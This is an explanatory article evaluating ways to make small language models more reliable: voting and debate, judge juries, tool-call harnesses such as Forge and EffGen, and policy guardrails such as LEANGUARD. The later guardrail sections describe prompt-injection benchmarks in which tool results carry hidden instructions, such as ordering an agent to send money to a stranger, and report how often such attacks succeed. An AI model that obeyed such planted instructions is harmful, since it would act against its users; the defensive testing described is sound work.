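A fault in their setup nearly led Ferreira and colleagues to report that debate was worse than voting. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a debate transcript grows every round. Five models wrote such long answers that the transcript filled the window and left no room for a final answer. The software scored the blank answers as wrong.

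When seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B debated, at least 93% of the final answers on three of the tasks were blank. Debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points until the researchers found the problem and reran the affected tests with a larger window, which reduced the gap to 0.06 points.

On a harder set of GPQA questions, a different limit, this time on answer length, produced the opposite error and made debate appear to lead by 3.2 points. The cap cut off eight reasoning models before they finished. This hurt the independent answers most, since debating models could finish sooner by building on what the others had written. With the proper cap, debate was 0.6 points behind, a difference that could easily be chance.

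Older comparisons may contain either error if nobody counted the blank or unfinished answers. As a rule of thumb, Ferreira and colleagues recommend a context window at least as large as the number of models times the number of rounds times the answer length. Three models that each write 10,000 tokens in each of three rounds would need a window of about 90,000 tokens.

### Small models as judges

Voting can also combine several models' judgements of another model's answer. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Each judge read a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, then marked the solution correct or incorrect. Each configuration produced 64,824 verdicts across mathematics, science and general reasoning.

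The best judge was Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, which gave the right verdict 89.55% of the time. Of all the possible three-model juries drawn from the five best judges, the best scored 89.61% and the worst 88.82%. The best jury was therefore only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than Phi-4 alone, and it needed about three times as many calls. If its members had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 97% of the time.

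Laddha and colleagues conclude that the judges share most of their mistakes. The simple model described earlier assumes that voters are either all right or all wrong on some fraction of items and independent on the rest. Under that model, the result would imply an error correlation of about 0.95, far above the 0.39 in Kohli's panel of nine judges.

Part of the overlap in errors may come from the scoring. On the easier science questions, the judge mainly had to compare the chosen option with the correct one, yet Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B all scored between 87.8% and 88.1%. All three could have stopped near 88% if the software that decides which solutions are right misread some of them. Every accurate judge would then be marked wrong on the same items, and voting could not correct this.

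Debate made the judges worse in all seven configurations run with the standard token limit. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04% after debate, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone. The best team of different models scored 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member. When judges in the Qwen3-4B debates disagreed at first, a judge with the right verdict switched to the wrong one in 35–40% of cases.

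The judges in these debates all had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't show what would happen if the best judges debated. The mixed teams were again compared with their strongest member rather than with a vote among the same judges, so some of their loss may come from the weaker members.

### Extra roles or a larger model

A developer could also use the extra computation to run a bigger model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on 300 real claims. Every method received the same passages of evidence and couldn't search for more. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

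The most elaborate method, the Tribunal, gives models different roles. Two models quote passages for or against the claim, and ordinary code checks that the quotations exist. A third model, the auditor, reads each quotation without being told which side it was meant to support. Code derives the verdict from the findings the auditor confirms. If the auditor confirms none, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as "not enough information".

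| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| One 9-billion-parameter judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| One 27-billion-parameter judge | 156 | 3,824 |
| Vote over five readings by the 9-billion judge | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal of 9-billion models | 164 | 17,244 |
| 9-billion judge, overruled when the Tribunal decides | 195 | about 21,000 |

The larger judge did worse because it answered "not enough information" more often. In one case, the claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The smaller judge accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, while the larger one answered "not enough information". When they reached a definite verdict, the larger judge was right 81% of the time and the smaller one 75%.

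This is weak evidence that smaller models make better judges in general. The researchers developed the prompt using the 9-billion-parameter model, and they ran every model in a compressed form with its reasoning mode turned off. A prompt written for the larger model might have closed the gap. The result shows that replacing a small model with a larger one can make a working system worse if nobody adjusts the prompt.

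The vote of five gained 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.7), and letting the Tribunal overrule the judge gained 3.0. People can check the passages the Tribunal quotes, but its verdicts can still be wrong. In a separate test, the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims, and the Tribunal still reached definite verdicts on 38 of the 300 claims. For example, it rejected the claim that a year of veganism saves 365 animals by quoting an unrelated passage about a prank website called React 365.

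Using an auditor from a different developer didn't make the Tribunal's errors more independent of the judge's. Pavlíček and colleagues measured how much two judges' errors overlapped beyond what their accuracy alone would predict, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap. The overlap was 0.78 between Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model and Google's Gemma 4 31B. It was only 0.52 between two Qwen judges of different sizes, largely because one gave verdicts more readily than the other.

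### Why pooling helped in one study and not in another

Ferreira and colleagues advise developers to pool different small models, and report that weak models pooled this way score 10 to 20 points higher than the best model in the group. Laddha and colleagues found that pooling the best small judges gained almost nothing. The results are compatible because the two studies measured different things.

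| | Weaker models answering questions | Best small judges marking solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Four or five | Two |
| Accuracy of each model alone | Often below 70% | 88–90% |
| Votes counted | Nine, three from each model | Three, one from each model |
| Baseline | Best member without voting | Best judge's single verdict |
| Overlap in errors | Low enough for votes to help | Probably very high |
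| Gain | At least 10 points in selected cases | 0.06 points |

Whether voting helps weak models depends heavily on the number of possible answers. As calculated earlier, when three independent voters are each 40% accurate and there are two options, their majority vote is right only 35.2% of the time. With four options, the correct answer can win without a majority. If the wrong votes are spread evenly and ties are broken at random, the vote is right 44.8% of the time. Judges that can only return "correct" or "incorrect" don't have this advantage, because all the wrong votes go to the same option.

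The figure of 10 to 20 points also comes from favourable cases. It is based on 19 combinations of team and task in which the team beat its best member by at least 10 points. The main experiment alone had 320 combinations. The vote gained an average of 16.4 points in those 19 cases, but because they were chosen for their large gains, that average is a poor guide to what a typical team would gain.

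Much of the gain may not require different models. Four of the models averaged below 60% across GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they worked alone. When each voted over nine of its own answers, they gained an average of 16 points on MMLU and 22 on CommonsenseQA. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, had scored 17% on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%. The scoring software probably could not read many of its single answers, and a vote could recover from that as long as the software could read some of the nine.

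Teams of three strong models, voting over nine answers in total, averaged 93.2% across the four automatically scored tasks. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the strong models, averaged 93.5% when voting over nine of its own answers. The comparison is imperfect because not every team included Qwen3.5-27B, but it gives no sign that a mixed team would beat the best model with the same number of answers.

SLM-MUX falls between these extremes. Its models had moderate but unequal ability, and some were better at particular kinds of question. It gained up to 3.8 points over the best model's own vote, a more realistic expectation for a well-chosen group than 10 to 20 points.

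### What to measure before adding a model

A developer should first run a budget-matched control on labelled examples of the real task. If the planned system takes three answers from each of three models, the control is a vote over nine answers from the best of the three. For a refund task, the labelled examples would be past complaints with the correct refund amounts.

The next step is to count how many of the control's errors the group corrects and how many of the control's correct answers it gets wrong. In the fact-checking study, the vote of five corrected 17 of the single judge's verdicts and got 7 wrong that the judge had right, for a net gain of 10 in 300. Detecting small gains takes many examples. Even with 300 claims, the study could reliably detect only differences of about four points or more, and most of its comparisons needed a difference of seven or eight points.

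Whether another model could help depends on the errors that remain. If a candidate gives the same wrong amount as the current model, its vote will only reinforce the mistake. If it is consistently wrong where the current model is right, SLM-MUX may select its wrong answer. The most useful candidate is right on many of the current model's failures and varies its answers when it is wrong. A model's developer is a poor predictor of this, as the overlap between Qwen and Gemma shows.

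Comparisons should count blank, unfinished and unreadable answers separately. Voting can hide these failures, but a larger context window or a clearer output format can prevent them at much lower cost. A malformed tool call may need only a validator and a retry, not eight extra answers or a second model.

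## Ablation studies of harnesses that validate and retry tool calls

In an ablation study of a guardrail harness, researchers run the whole harness, then switch off one part at a time to see how far the score drops. Forge suits ablation because developers can switch off each of its guardrails separately. Its creator, Zambelli, an AI director at Texas Instruments, reports that Forge raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from about 53% to 99%. Much of that gain depends on what happened when a tool call failed in the runs without Forge.

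### One malformed call, step by step

Suppose the shop's model has to refund the broken clock and writes this:

`I'll refund the clock now. {"name": "refund_customer", "arguments": {"order_id": "W1042", "amount": 25.00}}`

The amount is right, but the model put the call inside a line of prose and wrote `refund_customer`, when the shop's tool is named `issue_refund`.

Rescue parsing deals with the first fault. Small models often write tool calls in a format the surrounding software doesn't expect, such as JSON inside a code block or the special tags that Mistral and Qwen models use. Forge's code searches the text for these patterns, extracts the tool call and rewrites it in the standard format, without running the model again.

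Forge also checks the tool's name against the developer's list of declared tools. Since `refund_customer` isn't on the list, Forge doesn't run the call. It adds an error message to the conversation, saying that the tool doesn't exist and listing the ones that do, and runs the model again. By default, Forge allows three such retries. If the model still fails, Forge raises an error for the developer's program to handle.

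Other guardrails deal with calls that look valid on their own. Step enforcement lets the developer require the model to read an order before refunding it. If the model calls `issue_refund` first, Forge blocks the call and names the missing step. Error recovery covers calls that pass every check but fail when the function runs, perhaps because the order number doesn't exist. Forge returns the failure to the model as a message, so the program doesn't crash.

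A search that finds nothing is harder to handle, because the function has run without an error. Forge lets the developer raise a separate error for this case, so that the model doesn't mistake an empty result for data. In the tests by Sethi and colleagues described earlier, the main model was far more likely to invent a value when the tool's status read "ok".

The last guardrail, context compaction, shortens the conversation when it gets too long. Long conversations are a particular problem on cheap hardware. Zambelli found that Ollama and Llamafile, two popular programs for running local models, move work to the computer's main processor without warning when the graphics card runs out of memory, which makes the model 10 to 100 times slower. Forge checks the available memory at the start and limits the conversation's length to fit.

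The error messages come from templates, and each retry calls the same model again, so no second model is involved.

### Why small models get a tool for talking

Small models often reply in prose when they should call a tool. A harness can't simply reject all prose, because the model needs some way to tell the customer that the job is finished.

Forge solves this by adding a tool named `respond`, whose argument is a message to the user. The model now has to call a tool every time, even to reply to the user. Forge extracts the message from the call, so the user sees ordinary text. Zambelli writes in the documentation that this tool is essential for models of about 8 billion parameters, which can't reliably choose between writing text and calling a tool.

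The harness can then treat any bare prose as a mistake and prompt the model again. It doesn't check whether the message is true. Step enforcement could block a message about the refund until `issue_refund` has run, but it would not detect a wrong amount.

### What each part contributed

The main study ran 18 test scenarios 50 times each for 97 combinations of model and serving software. Some scenarios needed only two steps, while others had dead ends or misleading names.

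| Model | Without Forge | With Forge |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8-billion-parameter Ministral | about 53% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 87.2% | 100% |

The ablation produced these results:

| Part switched off | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Retry messages | 24 to 49 points lower |
| Error recovery | About 10 points lower |
| Step enforcement | Mattered only for models that took steps out of order |
| Rescue parsing | No significant change |
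| Context compaction | No significant change |

Zambelli tested these differences with McNemar's test, which compares paired runs and counts only the pairs in which exactly one run succeeded. If a guardrail had no effect, each version should succeed in about half of those pairs. Error recovery had a significant effect for every model tested.

The result for rescue parsing is surprising, since the same launch discussion describes it as the biggest practical benefit of Forge's proxy version, especially for Mistral models. A likely explanation is that when rescue parsing is off, a badly formatted call triggers an error message, and the model may correct the format when it retries. Switching off one part at a time therefore understates the value of parts that can substitute for each other. Rescue parsing may still save time by avoiding some retries, which a success rate would not measure.

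Compaction was probably rarely needed, because most of the test conversations were short. It may matter more in long coding sessions, where Zambelli has seen models of around 14 billion parameters get worse well before they reach their official context limit.

Running each scenario 50 times gives a precise score for those 18 scenarios but much less evidence about other tasks. Each scenario is worth 5.6 percentage points, so failing two on every run would lower the score by 11 points, about as much as switching off error recovery did.

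A later ablation examined hidden reasoning, the text some models write before a tool call. Forge used to include all this reasoning in the prompt at every later step. In about 170,000 runs of models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, Zambelli compared keeping all the reasoning, keeping only the latest, and keeping none. Removing it all made no significant difference overall and saved tokens, so Forge now does this by default.

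### The baseline had no second chance

Without the retry mechanism, every model scored 0% on error recovery, including the leading commercial ones. Zambelli calls this "an architectural absence" rather than a gap in capability. Without Forge, a failed tool call could end the task, so even a model capable of correcting its mistake had no chance to do it.

The ablation therefore shows that letting a model retry is much better than not letting it. It doesn't show that Forge is better than the harnesses developers already use, because many of those also return errors to the model. For example, the programmer Ronacher describes how Pi, a coding harness, rejects a file edit call when the model adds invented arguments, then has the model try again.

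The reported ablation compares Forge's retry messages with no retry messages at all. A stronger control would return the raw error to the model and allow the same number of retries, so that the difference between it and Forge would measure the value of Forge's own messages. A small model plausibly benefits from an error that lists the available tools, since a bare "not found" doesn't indicate what to do next.

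In the release notes for version 0.7.5, Zambelli says that all the earlier Claude results also came from runs with extended thinking turned off, and calls this "the wrong baseline" for tests that involve reasoning. The claim that an 8-billion-parameter model in Forge outperforms Claude Sonnet without Forge therefore compares a model that could retry with one that could neither retry nor use extended thinking.

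When both models used Forge, they scored 99.3% and 100%. With so few failures, it is hard to tell which model is better. The gap between them was larger on a later, harder set of tests.

### Why Forge's scores differ between versions

Published figures for Forge come from tests with different numbers of scenarios. The conference listing for ACM CAIS 2026, where Zambelli presented Forge as a demonstration, describes a nine-scenario test. The launch post reports the 18-scenario study, and later versions of the software use 26 scenarios, eight of which require more advanced reasoning.

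| Version | Scenarios | 8B model without Forge | 8B model with Forge | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conference listing | 9 | Not given | 99% | Not given separately |
| Launch post | 18 | about 53% | 99.3% | 87.2% without, 100% with |
| Software version 0.6.0 | 26 | Not given | 86.5% | 85% without, 98% with |
| Software version 0.7.0 | 26 | Single digits | 84.4% | Not rerun |

In version 0.6.0, with both models using Forge, the best small model failed 13.5% of the time, almost seven times as often as Sonnet 4.6, which failed 2% of the time. This fits the conference listing's conclusion that differences in intelligence remain on tasks that need more reasoning.

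The scores without Forge are harder to reconcile. If an 8-billion-parameter model still scored 53% on the original 18 scenarios and failed every run of the eight new ones, its average would be about 37%. A single-digit score means something else also changed, possibly the model's settings or its format for tool calls. The reported gain grew from 46 points to at least 75, even though the score with Forge fell, because the score without Forge fell further.

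Some of the improvement between versions also came from removing weak models. Version 0.7.0 dropped several that had scored below 30% without guardrails, which raised the lowest score on the published leaderboard by 16.9 points. On the 21 combinations in both versions, the average rose by 0.7 points, within the margin of error.

The change in version 0.7.0 is useful evidence about the wording and placement of error messages. That version presented some corrections as the results of failed tool calls, which models have often seen in training, instead of as messages from the user. Zambelli made the change after gpt-oss-120b, a large model, repeatedly ran out of attempts under the old arrangement. On average, it made no detectable difference to the smaller models in the test.

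### Replication and wrong answers that finish

The same person designed Forge and its tests, so the guardrails may fit those tests unusually well. Forge's designer acknowledges this risk but says that the eight harder scenarios were added later, with no change to the guardrails. If so, the improvement on the harder scenarios is some evidence that Forge wasn't merely tuned to the original 18.

The software and test results are public, so other people can repeat the measurements. One user did so on a small scale with a heavily compressed 8-billion-parameter model and posted the results in the launch discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers:

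| Tests | Setup | Runs finished | Correct answers | Finished but wrong |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Broad set, 72 runs | Without Forge | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Broad set, 72 runs | With Forge | 72 | 48 | 24 |
| Advanced reasoning, 24 runs | Without Forge | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Advanced reasoning, 24 runs | With Forge | 24 | 3 | 21 |

On the broad set, Forge added 30 correct answers. On the reasoning tasks, it let every run finish but added no correct answers, and the number of finished runs with wrong answers rose from 6 to 21.

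This informal test had few runs and used Forge's own scenarios, so it isn't independent evidence about other kinds of work. But it shows why completion and accuracy need separate scores. A harness can turn a crash into a run that finishes normally with the wrong result. Someone is likely to notice if the shop's software crashes before issuing a refund, but nobody may check if it finishes normally and refunds the wrong amount.

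Zambelli responds to such concerns by saying that Forge deals with "just execution of tool calls", not the quality of the model's decisions. The tests likewise stress the recovery process and don't attempt to measure how well an agent would do a whole job.

Another developer in the discussion reported similar benefits from a separate harness. On selected tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs, 13-billion-parameter models went from completing about 20% to completing all of them. This is weak evidence because the developer chose the tasks and was promoting a related product. Still, one case shows how retries can help. A 9-billion-parameter model failed four times to write a valid call to a complicated file-editing tool, then switched to a simpler tool that edited one line at a time.

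### The same weights at 7% and 83%

The serving software, which loads a model's weights, formats the prompt and returns the output, can matter as much as the guardrails. In Zambelli's main study, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo scored 7% on llama-server and 83% on Llamafile with identical weights. In the earlier nine-scenario study, the same weights scored 0% on one program and 78% on another.

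The comparison between llama-server and Llamafile changes both the serving software and the method of calling tools. On llama-server, the model used native function calling, in which the developer supplies a list of tools and the serving software converts it into a format associated with the model. On Llamafile, it used prompt mode, in which the harness describes the tools in ordinary text and finds the call in the model's reply.

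Forge's author later said that Llamafile led by only 4 or 5 points when llama-server also used prompt mode, and suggested that Mistral-Nemo's template for native calling was faulty. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the format of the tool calls rather than the serving program.

Prompt mode isn't the best choice for every model. According to the release notes for version 0.7.0, the effect depends on the model family, and version 0.7.3 made native calling the default for Forge's proxy. Zambelli runs Microsoft's phi-4 only in prompt mode because the model wasn't trained on the usual format for native calls.

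A developer should therefore test both formats before buying a larger model or adding a reviewer. A benchmark score for a small model is also hard to reproduce unless the report names the serving software, the call format and the model's settings.

### Preventing a malformed call

A validator rejects a bad call after the model has written it. Constrained decoding stops the model from writing one in the first place.

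At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Constrained decoding uses a grammar, a set of rules for valid output, to work out which tokens are allowed. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

new probability = original probability ÷ total probability of the allowed tokens

Suppose the refund tool requires a number for the amount, and each number is a single token. For the next token, the model assigns a 60% probability to a quotation mark, which would begin the text "twenty-five", 30% to 25, and 10% to 65. The grammar rules out the quotation mark, so the probability of 25 rises to 75% and that of 65 to 25%.

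With the grammar, the model can no longer write "twenty-five", but it is more likely to request the wrong refund. Without the grammar, it would have written an invalid call 60% of the time, and a validator could have triggered a retry. Now every call has the right format, so a format check will never trigger one.

Constrained decoding suits small local models because their users control the software that chooses each token. It could prevent many of the failures in *Beyond Fluent Generation*, because most of the failed outputs had no usable JSON, but some of the resulting calls might still contain wrong values.

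The developer must also write a grammar that permits everything the model may legitimately do. A grammar that allows only shop tools would prevent the model from replying to the customer, unless one of those tools sends messages, as Forge's `respond` does.

Some errors appear only when the tool runs. When a reader asked how Forge differs from Outlines, a library for producing structured output, Zambelli gave the example of a file path that has the right format but points to a file that doesn't exist. A grammar would usually accept the path, but Forge can run the search, catch the error and return it to the model.

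Constrained decoding and retries can therefore work together, with the grammar preventing format errors and the retry loop handling tool failures. Neither Forge's reported ablation nor the one for EffGen, another harness for small models, tests constrained decoding separately, so they provide no estimate of how many retries it would prevent.

### EffGen and the value of everything except retries

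Unlike the Forge evaluation, EffGen's main comparison allowed all the harnesses to retry. Srivastava and colleagues tested EffGen against three general-purpose harnesses, LangChain, AutoGen and Smolagents, and gave all four the same tools, a five-minute limit and up to five retries after tool errors. They also tested each model with direct prompting and no harness.

The 13 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming, search, memory and general knowledge. These are the average scores for Qwen2.5 models:

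| Model size | Model alone | Best other harness | EffGen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 billion | 34.3% | 33.6% | 47.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.6% | 43.7% | 56.8% |
| 7 billion | 50.8% | 51.7% | 63.1% |
| 14 billion | 54.5% | 59.1% | 66.4% |
| 32 billion | 58.3% | 65.0% | 71.0% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored lower in each of the other three harnesses than it did alone. Retries didn't make up for prompts and procedures that the small model handled badly. On one set of science questions, for example, it scored 67.2% alone, 59.1% in LangChain and 53.8% in AutoGen. It often abandoned a correct answer after reading retrieved material. The 32-billion-parameter model's score changed much less.

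EffGen has four main parts. One rewrites prompts by shortening stock phrases, splitting long sentences and turning instructions into bullet points. Another estimates how difficult a task is and decides whether to split it up. A third does the splitting, and a memory system stores and retrieves earlier information. Srivastava and colleagues removed each part separately:

| Part removed | Loss at 1.5 billion | Loss at 7 billion | Loss at 32 billion |
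|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt rewriting | 11.2 points | 8.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Difficulty estimate | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 7.9 points |
| Task splitting | 3.3 points | 4.7 points | 5.5 points |
| Memory | 1.8 points | 3.4 points | 3.7 points |

Prompt rewriting mattered most for the smallest model, while the other parts mattered more as models grew. The most useful part of a harness at 32 billion parameters may therefore not be the most useful at 1.5 billion.

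EffGen's ablation kept validation and retries, so its results don't conflict with Forge's. Forge found a large difference between allowing no retries and allowing some, while EffGen found that clearer prompts and better procedures still helped the model when every harness allowed retries.

Srivastava and colleagues also report scores for a version with all four parts removed, which they describe as a basic loop for reasoning and using tools. These scores match those of the model alone to two decimal places at all three sizes, even though the paper says the model alone used direct prompting. The scores with all four parts removed may therefore not come from a separate test of the loop, so the rows for the individual parts are more useful.

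The average gain also depends heavily on one benchmark. With a 7-billion-parameter model, EffGen raised the score on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, from 6% to 76%. This accounts for 5.4 of the 12.3 points EffGen added to the average over 13 benchmarks. The model alone had no search tool, so much of this gain may come from access to the web.

To check, the researchers gave the model the same search tool without the rest of EffGen. The model scored only 14%, so access to search was not enough. The other harnesses scored between 32% and 46%. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to writing better search queries, extracting the relevant results and trying a new query when a search failed. Smolagents sometimes searched for "answer question", which is a valid query but useless.

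Some benchmark samples appear to be small. Every SimpleQA score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 questions. The scores on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require several tools, are consistent with 32 questions. With that sample size, EffGen's improvement on GAIA with a 7-billion-parameter model, from 12.5% to 21.9%, would be only three more correct answers.

EffGen lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school arithmetic problems, from 72.5% to 68.1%. LangChain lowered the same model's score on competition mathematics from 65.8% to 41.2%. Developers should also test the model without the harness, especially on tasks that don't need tools.

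Strong models can have trouble with a harness too. Ronacher found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 invented extra arguments when calling Pi's editing tool, although the edits themselves were usually correct. Older Claude models didn't make this mistake. The finding concerns one tool, but it shows that a more capable model isn't always better at following a particular call format, so developers have a reason to keep validators when they upgrade a model.

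### Rules in code and failures without an error

*From Prompts to Contracts* (2026), a study of harnesses for business use, compared three approaches. One wrote the rules into the prompt and relied on the model to follow them, another enforced the rules in code, and the third used an external guardrail. All three used Claude Sonnet 4 and the same scenarios, so differences in the model couldn't explain the result.

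Removing the checks in code let rule violations reach the reader, and the difference was statistically significant. The test is useful because it compares enforcing rules in code with giving clear instructions, a simpler option that a developer might choose instead. But it used a large model, so the effect may differ in size for an 8-billion-parameter one.

Code can enforce a rule only when it has the information needed to detect a violation. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested seven open models on tasks in which a data service failed without returning an error. With no guardrail, the models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with such a failure. A checklist reduced this only to 72.3%, and a reviewer only to 73.8%.

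The study's own harness, SilentGuard, makes extra queries to check the count and acts on the results. It produced fewer wrong answers than blind retries for all seven models.

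## Tests of guardrails that judge whether an action is correct or permitted

Format checks and retry messages deal with calls that the software can't run, but a call that runs perfectly can still be a mistake. Suppose the shop's policy says that a refund must go back to the card that paid for the order, and the model writes this:

`{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "W1042", "amount": 25.00, "refund_to": "gift_card"}}`

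A format validator checks the call only against the tool's specification, which allows `gift_card` because some customers pay with gift cards. The call therefore passes, even though the shop doesn't permit it.

A guardrail can detect the violation only if it has the customer's payment method, which isn't in the call. Other rules depend on earlier events, such as the customer confirming the refund. A call can also be permitted but wrong, such as the $65 refund, which a cap at the order total would allow.

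A developer can give a model the tool call, the conversation and the policy, and ask for a verdict. The model can interpret the customer's complaint, but it may misjudge the call. The developer can instead translate the policy into code that looks up the payment record and applies the rule. The code gives consistent verdicts, but it covers only the rules someone has written and the facts it can look up.

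### How much of a policy code can enforce

Programmable rules for language models date back to at least 2023, when the chipmaker NVIDIA released the toolkit described in *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023). Developers used it to write rules for a conversation, such as declining political questions, but a model still had to work out which rule applied to each message. The toolkit called the model three times in sequence for each reply, which roughly tripled the cost and the waiting time.

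In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) sorted 126 requirements from policies for three agent benchmarks and judged that code could enforce 93 (74%) without a model. For τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*, the figure was 42 of 51. Most needed only a simple check before the tool runs, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

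The other requirements concerned tone, invented information, or the order of a conversation, or they needed interpretation. Under one τ²-bench rule, for example, the agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't reliably tell what counts as asking. The share of enforceable rules also varies by field. For a medical records assistant, it was only 34 of 57. The benchmark had no policy for that assistant, so Hong and colleagues generated one with language models.

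In the same study, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, a better model, cut the share of τ²-bench runs with a rule violation from 52% to 20%. Enforcing the rules in code removed a large class of violations without lowering the task completion rate.

### GuardianAgentBench and a large model as judge

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails that rely on a model's judgement. The benchmark has 580 simulated tasks in customer service, email, calendars, business data, finance and internal company knowledge. In one task, a customer asks for all orders from the past 30 days. The agent must fetch the customer's profile and today's date, then request orders for that period.

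In 182 of the tasks, a tool returns a problematic result, such as an error, several possible matches or hidden instructions. In one version of the orders task, the tool returns only three of the five orders but gives the total as five. The agent should report that two orders are missing and not invent them.

Naik and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max and GPT-OSS-120B in three agent frameworks (LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara). A task counted as correct only if the agent made the expected calls and gave an accurate reply. Claude in Vectara scored highest, at 74.8%. Changing the framework moved a model's score by only about 1 to 4 points.

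Leaving out a required call was the most common failure for every model, accounting for 36% to 57% of failures. A validator that inspects each proposed call has no call to reject in these cases.

The guardrails consist of three checks that run at the same time before a tool runs:

- Do the arguments fit the tool's specification and make sense in context?
- Has the agent skipped a tool that it needed?
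- Is the call redundant or irrelevant?

The paper describes these checks as lightweight and rule-based, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out all three. The tool runs only if every check passes. Otherwise the harness sends feedback and, after two failed retries, blocks the call.

The guardrails were tested only in LlamaIndex, where they raised the scores of all six models. The gains ranged from 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 for DeepSeek. Adding safety instructions to the prompt raised DeepSeek's score by 5.5 points but changed the scores of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 Pro by less than half a point.

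Claude Opus 4.5 originally failed 151 tasks and passed 429. With the guardrails, it passed 30 of the tasks it had failed and failed 2 of those it had passed, a net gain of 4.8 percentage points. The 2 wrong blocks are few compared with the 30 tasks gained, but they don't include false alarms that only made the agent retry, which could be much more common.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the tasks and scored the results, so the guardrails may have steered agents toward answers that the same model would mark as correct. Its scores matched human judgements in 56 of 60 sampled cases, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

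Naik and colleagues give no figures for cost or delay. Their design requires at least three extra calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 per step, and as many as nine if the agent uses both retries. The average task has about two steps, so the guardrails add at least six calls to a typical task.

None of the tested agents was a small model. The smallest with a published size has 120 billion parameters. Someone who runs an 8-billion-parameter agent at home could use Claude as the judge, but they would pay for several large-model calls per step and send the conversation to an outside company. Using a small model as the judge would avoid both problems, but the benchmark provides no evidence of how well that would work.

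### Small models that judge tool calls

There is some evidence on small judges from computer security. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, tested whether models could recognise unsafe tool calls before they run. One set of calls came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain hidden instructions, such as an order to send money to a stranger. It included 352 unsafe calls and 868 safe ones. The false-alarm rates below follow from the reported accuracy and catch rates:

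| Judge | Unsafe calls caught | Safe calls wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 25% |
| TS-Guard | 89% | 7% |

Qwen2.5-7B caught nearly all the unsafe tool calls because it flagged nearly every call, including safe ones. TS-Guard is the same 7-billion-parameter model after Mou and colleagues trained it to judge tool calls, and it flagged far fewer safe calls. Its training data didn't include AgentDojo, so it hadn't been trained on this test.

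In another test, TS-Guard also reduced how often hidden instructions succeeded against a small agent, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. These attacks succeeded in 86.5% of cases without a guardrail, 26.0% when TS-Guard returned only a safety rating, and 7.0% when it also explained the problem. With the explanations, the agent completed 58.1% of its legitimate tasks, up from 52.3% without a guardrail.

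A judge trained to spot attacks may be poor at detecting violations of a shop's rules. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested TS-Guard on τ²-bench, where most violations are ordinary mistakes. TS-Guard reduced the share of runs with a forbidden action only from 2.0% to 1.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How LEANGUARD decides

LEANGUARD enforces a policy through rules written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. To judge the gift-card refund, it would first intercept the call and take a snapshot of the shop's records, which show who placed the order, whether it has arrived and how the customer paid. It also keeps a journal of the agent's earlier actions.

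LEANGUARD doesn't count the agent's own statements or text inside a tool result as evidence. For example, it ignores a note in the order record that the customer has approved the refund. An approval counts only if the customer gives it for that exact action through a trusted confirmation screen, and each approval works only once.

LEANGUARD then evaluates the policy, which can contain three types of rule. A permit authorises a type of action, a requirement sets a condition on it, and a forbid rules it out. LEANGUARD admits a call under this condition:

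admit = at least one permit holds AND every applicable requirement holds AND no applicable forbid holds AND no check ends in an error

A missing record therefore leads to a denial. Rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to read an order's status before changing the order. The gift-card refund has a permit, since the agent may issue refunds, but LEANGUARD denies it because it fails the requirement on payment methods.

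LEANGUARD records each admitted call before the tool runs, so if the payment system is slow to respond, the agent can't issue a single-use refund again while the first result is still unknown.

After a denial, the agent receives the name of the broken rule and a hint in plain English, then tries to correct the call. LEANGUARD also has a search that can repair a call without using the model. It tries up to 32 edited versions and returns the first one it can prove the policy allows. For this refund, it would replace the gift card with the original card. The search isn't yet part of the running system, and Sankar and colleagues tested it only on recorded denials.

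### What the proofs guarantee

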